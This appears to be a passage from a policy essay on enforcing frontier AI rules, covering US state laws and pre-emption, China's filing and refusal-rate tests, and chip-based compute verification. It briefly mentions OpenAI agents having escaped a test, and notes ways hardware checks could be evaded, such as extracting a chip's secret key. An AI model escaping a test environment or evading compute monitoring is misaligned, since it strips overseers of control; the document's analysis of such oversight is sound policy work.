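California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Several authorities can therefore investigate the same developer. This helps when one of them lacks staff or political will, as when a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency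 From OpenAI*). But developers also have to follow several sets of definitions and deadlines.

Congress could pre-empt these laws by replacing them with a national one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn through a defence bill, but that attempt also failed. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties had objected to it, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may discourage a state from enforcing one.

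Companies can also challenge state laws in court. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI argued that the law unconstitutionally destroys trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A broad ruling for xAI could threaten other disclosure rules, including parts of the frontier laws.

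A single national standard would be easier to follow and enforce, provided it was at least as strong as the rules it replaced. Pre-emption without a working federal regulator would remove the authorities that have done much of the enforcement so far.

Rules are also hard to enforce against foreign developers. OpenAI argued in its letter that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if only their American competitors did. A state can fine a foreign company that has customers or assets there. It has little leverage over one that publishes model weights for free from abroad, although it can regulate the local businesses that use them. The EU applies its AI Act to foreign providers that sell in Europe, and requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and most general-purpose models to appoint a representative there.

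### China's filing system

China controls access to its market more directly. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, publishes lists of approved services and had listed 346 services by March 2025. Apps must display their model's name and filing number.

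Under a technical standard issued in 2024, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination and threats to the political system. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer.

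This partly solves New York's coverage problem, because anyone can see whether an app has a filing number. App stores can also act as gatekeepers. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the 2023 rules took effect.

The tests are a much better check on everyday speech than on rare disasters, because a service may give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The rules also exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public, so they would not have covered a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped. The regime also depends on censorship. Services must uphold "core socialist values", and a regulator can withhold a filing number over criticism of the government as well as over dangerous chemistry. Other countries could adopt the public register and the visible filing number without the political tests.

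### Checking chips and data centres

Some researchers want to verify compliance by monitoring the hardware. Code is easy to hide, but advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers, and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity and cooling. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s.

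The simplest proposals would require chip sellers and cloud companies to identify large customers and report very large training runs. Others would build the checks into the chips:

- **Location.** A chip answers a coded message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported AI chips.
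- **Training records.** Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training. The developer gives inspectors a record of its training runs, and they repeat small parts of a run to see whether the fingerprints match.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for a secret run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that the developer has declared all its chips and that nobody has tampered with them. Millions of existing chips lack the features needed for these checks, and an owner with enough time and skill may be able to extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer the checks from somewhere else. Repeating a calculation may also give slightly different results, because chips do not always add numbers in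 the same order.

Even perfect records would show only how much computing a developer did, not whether the resulting model was safe. They would also miss efficient models. At the same speed, DeepSeek's V3 would have needed only about 950 chips for 100 days, so an inspector looking for clusters of 29,000 chips would have had no reason to visit.

The main political objection is surveillance. If a chip reports its location or activity, a government can learn something about everyone who uses it. A remote off switch would also be a valuable target for hackers. Nvidia has publicly opposed putting kill switches and back doors in its chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspicions that chips it sold in China could be tracked or disabled.

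Supporters can fairly reply that only a few organisations own tens of thousands of AI chips, and that inspectors need fingerprints and totals, not customers' data, but this argument will weaken as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, close to some recent estimates, a model that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 120 in five years. Governments would then have to monitor the server rooms of ordinary companies and universities to keep watching for the same ability. Hardware checks are therefore most useful for the largest new models, and for delaying the spread of a dangerous ability by a few years while other defences improve.
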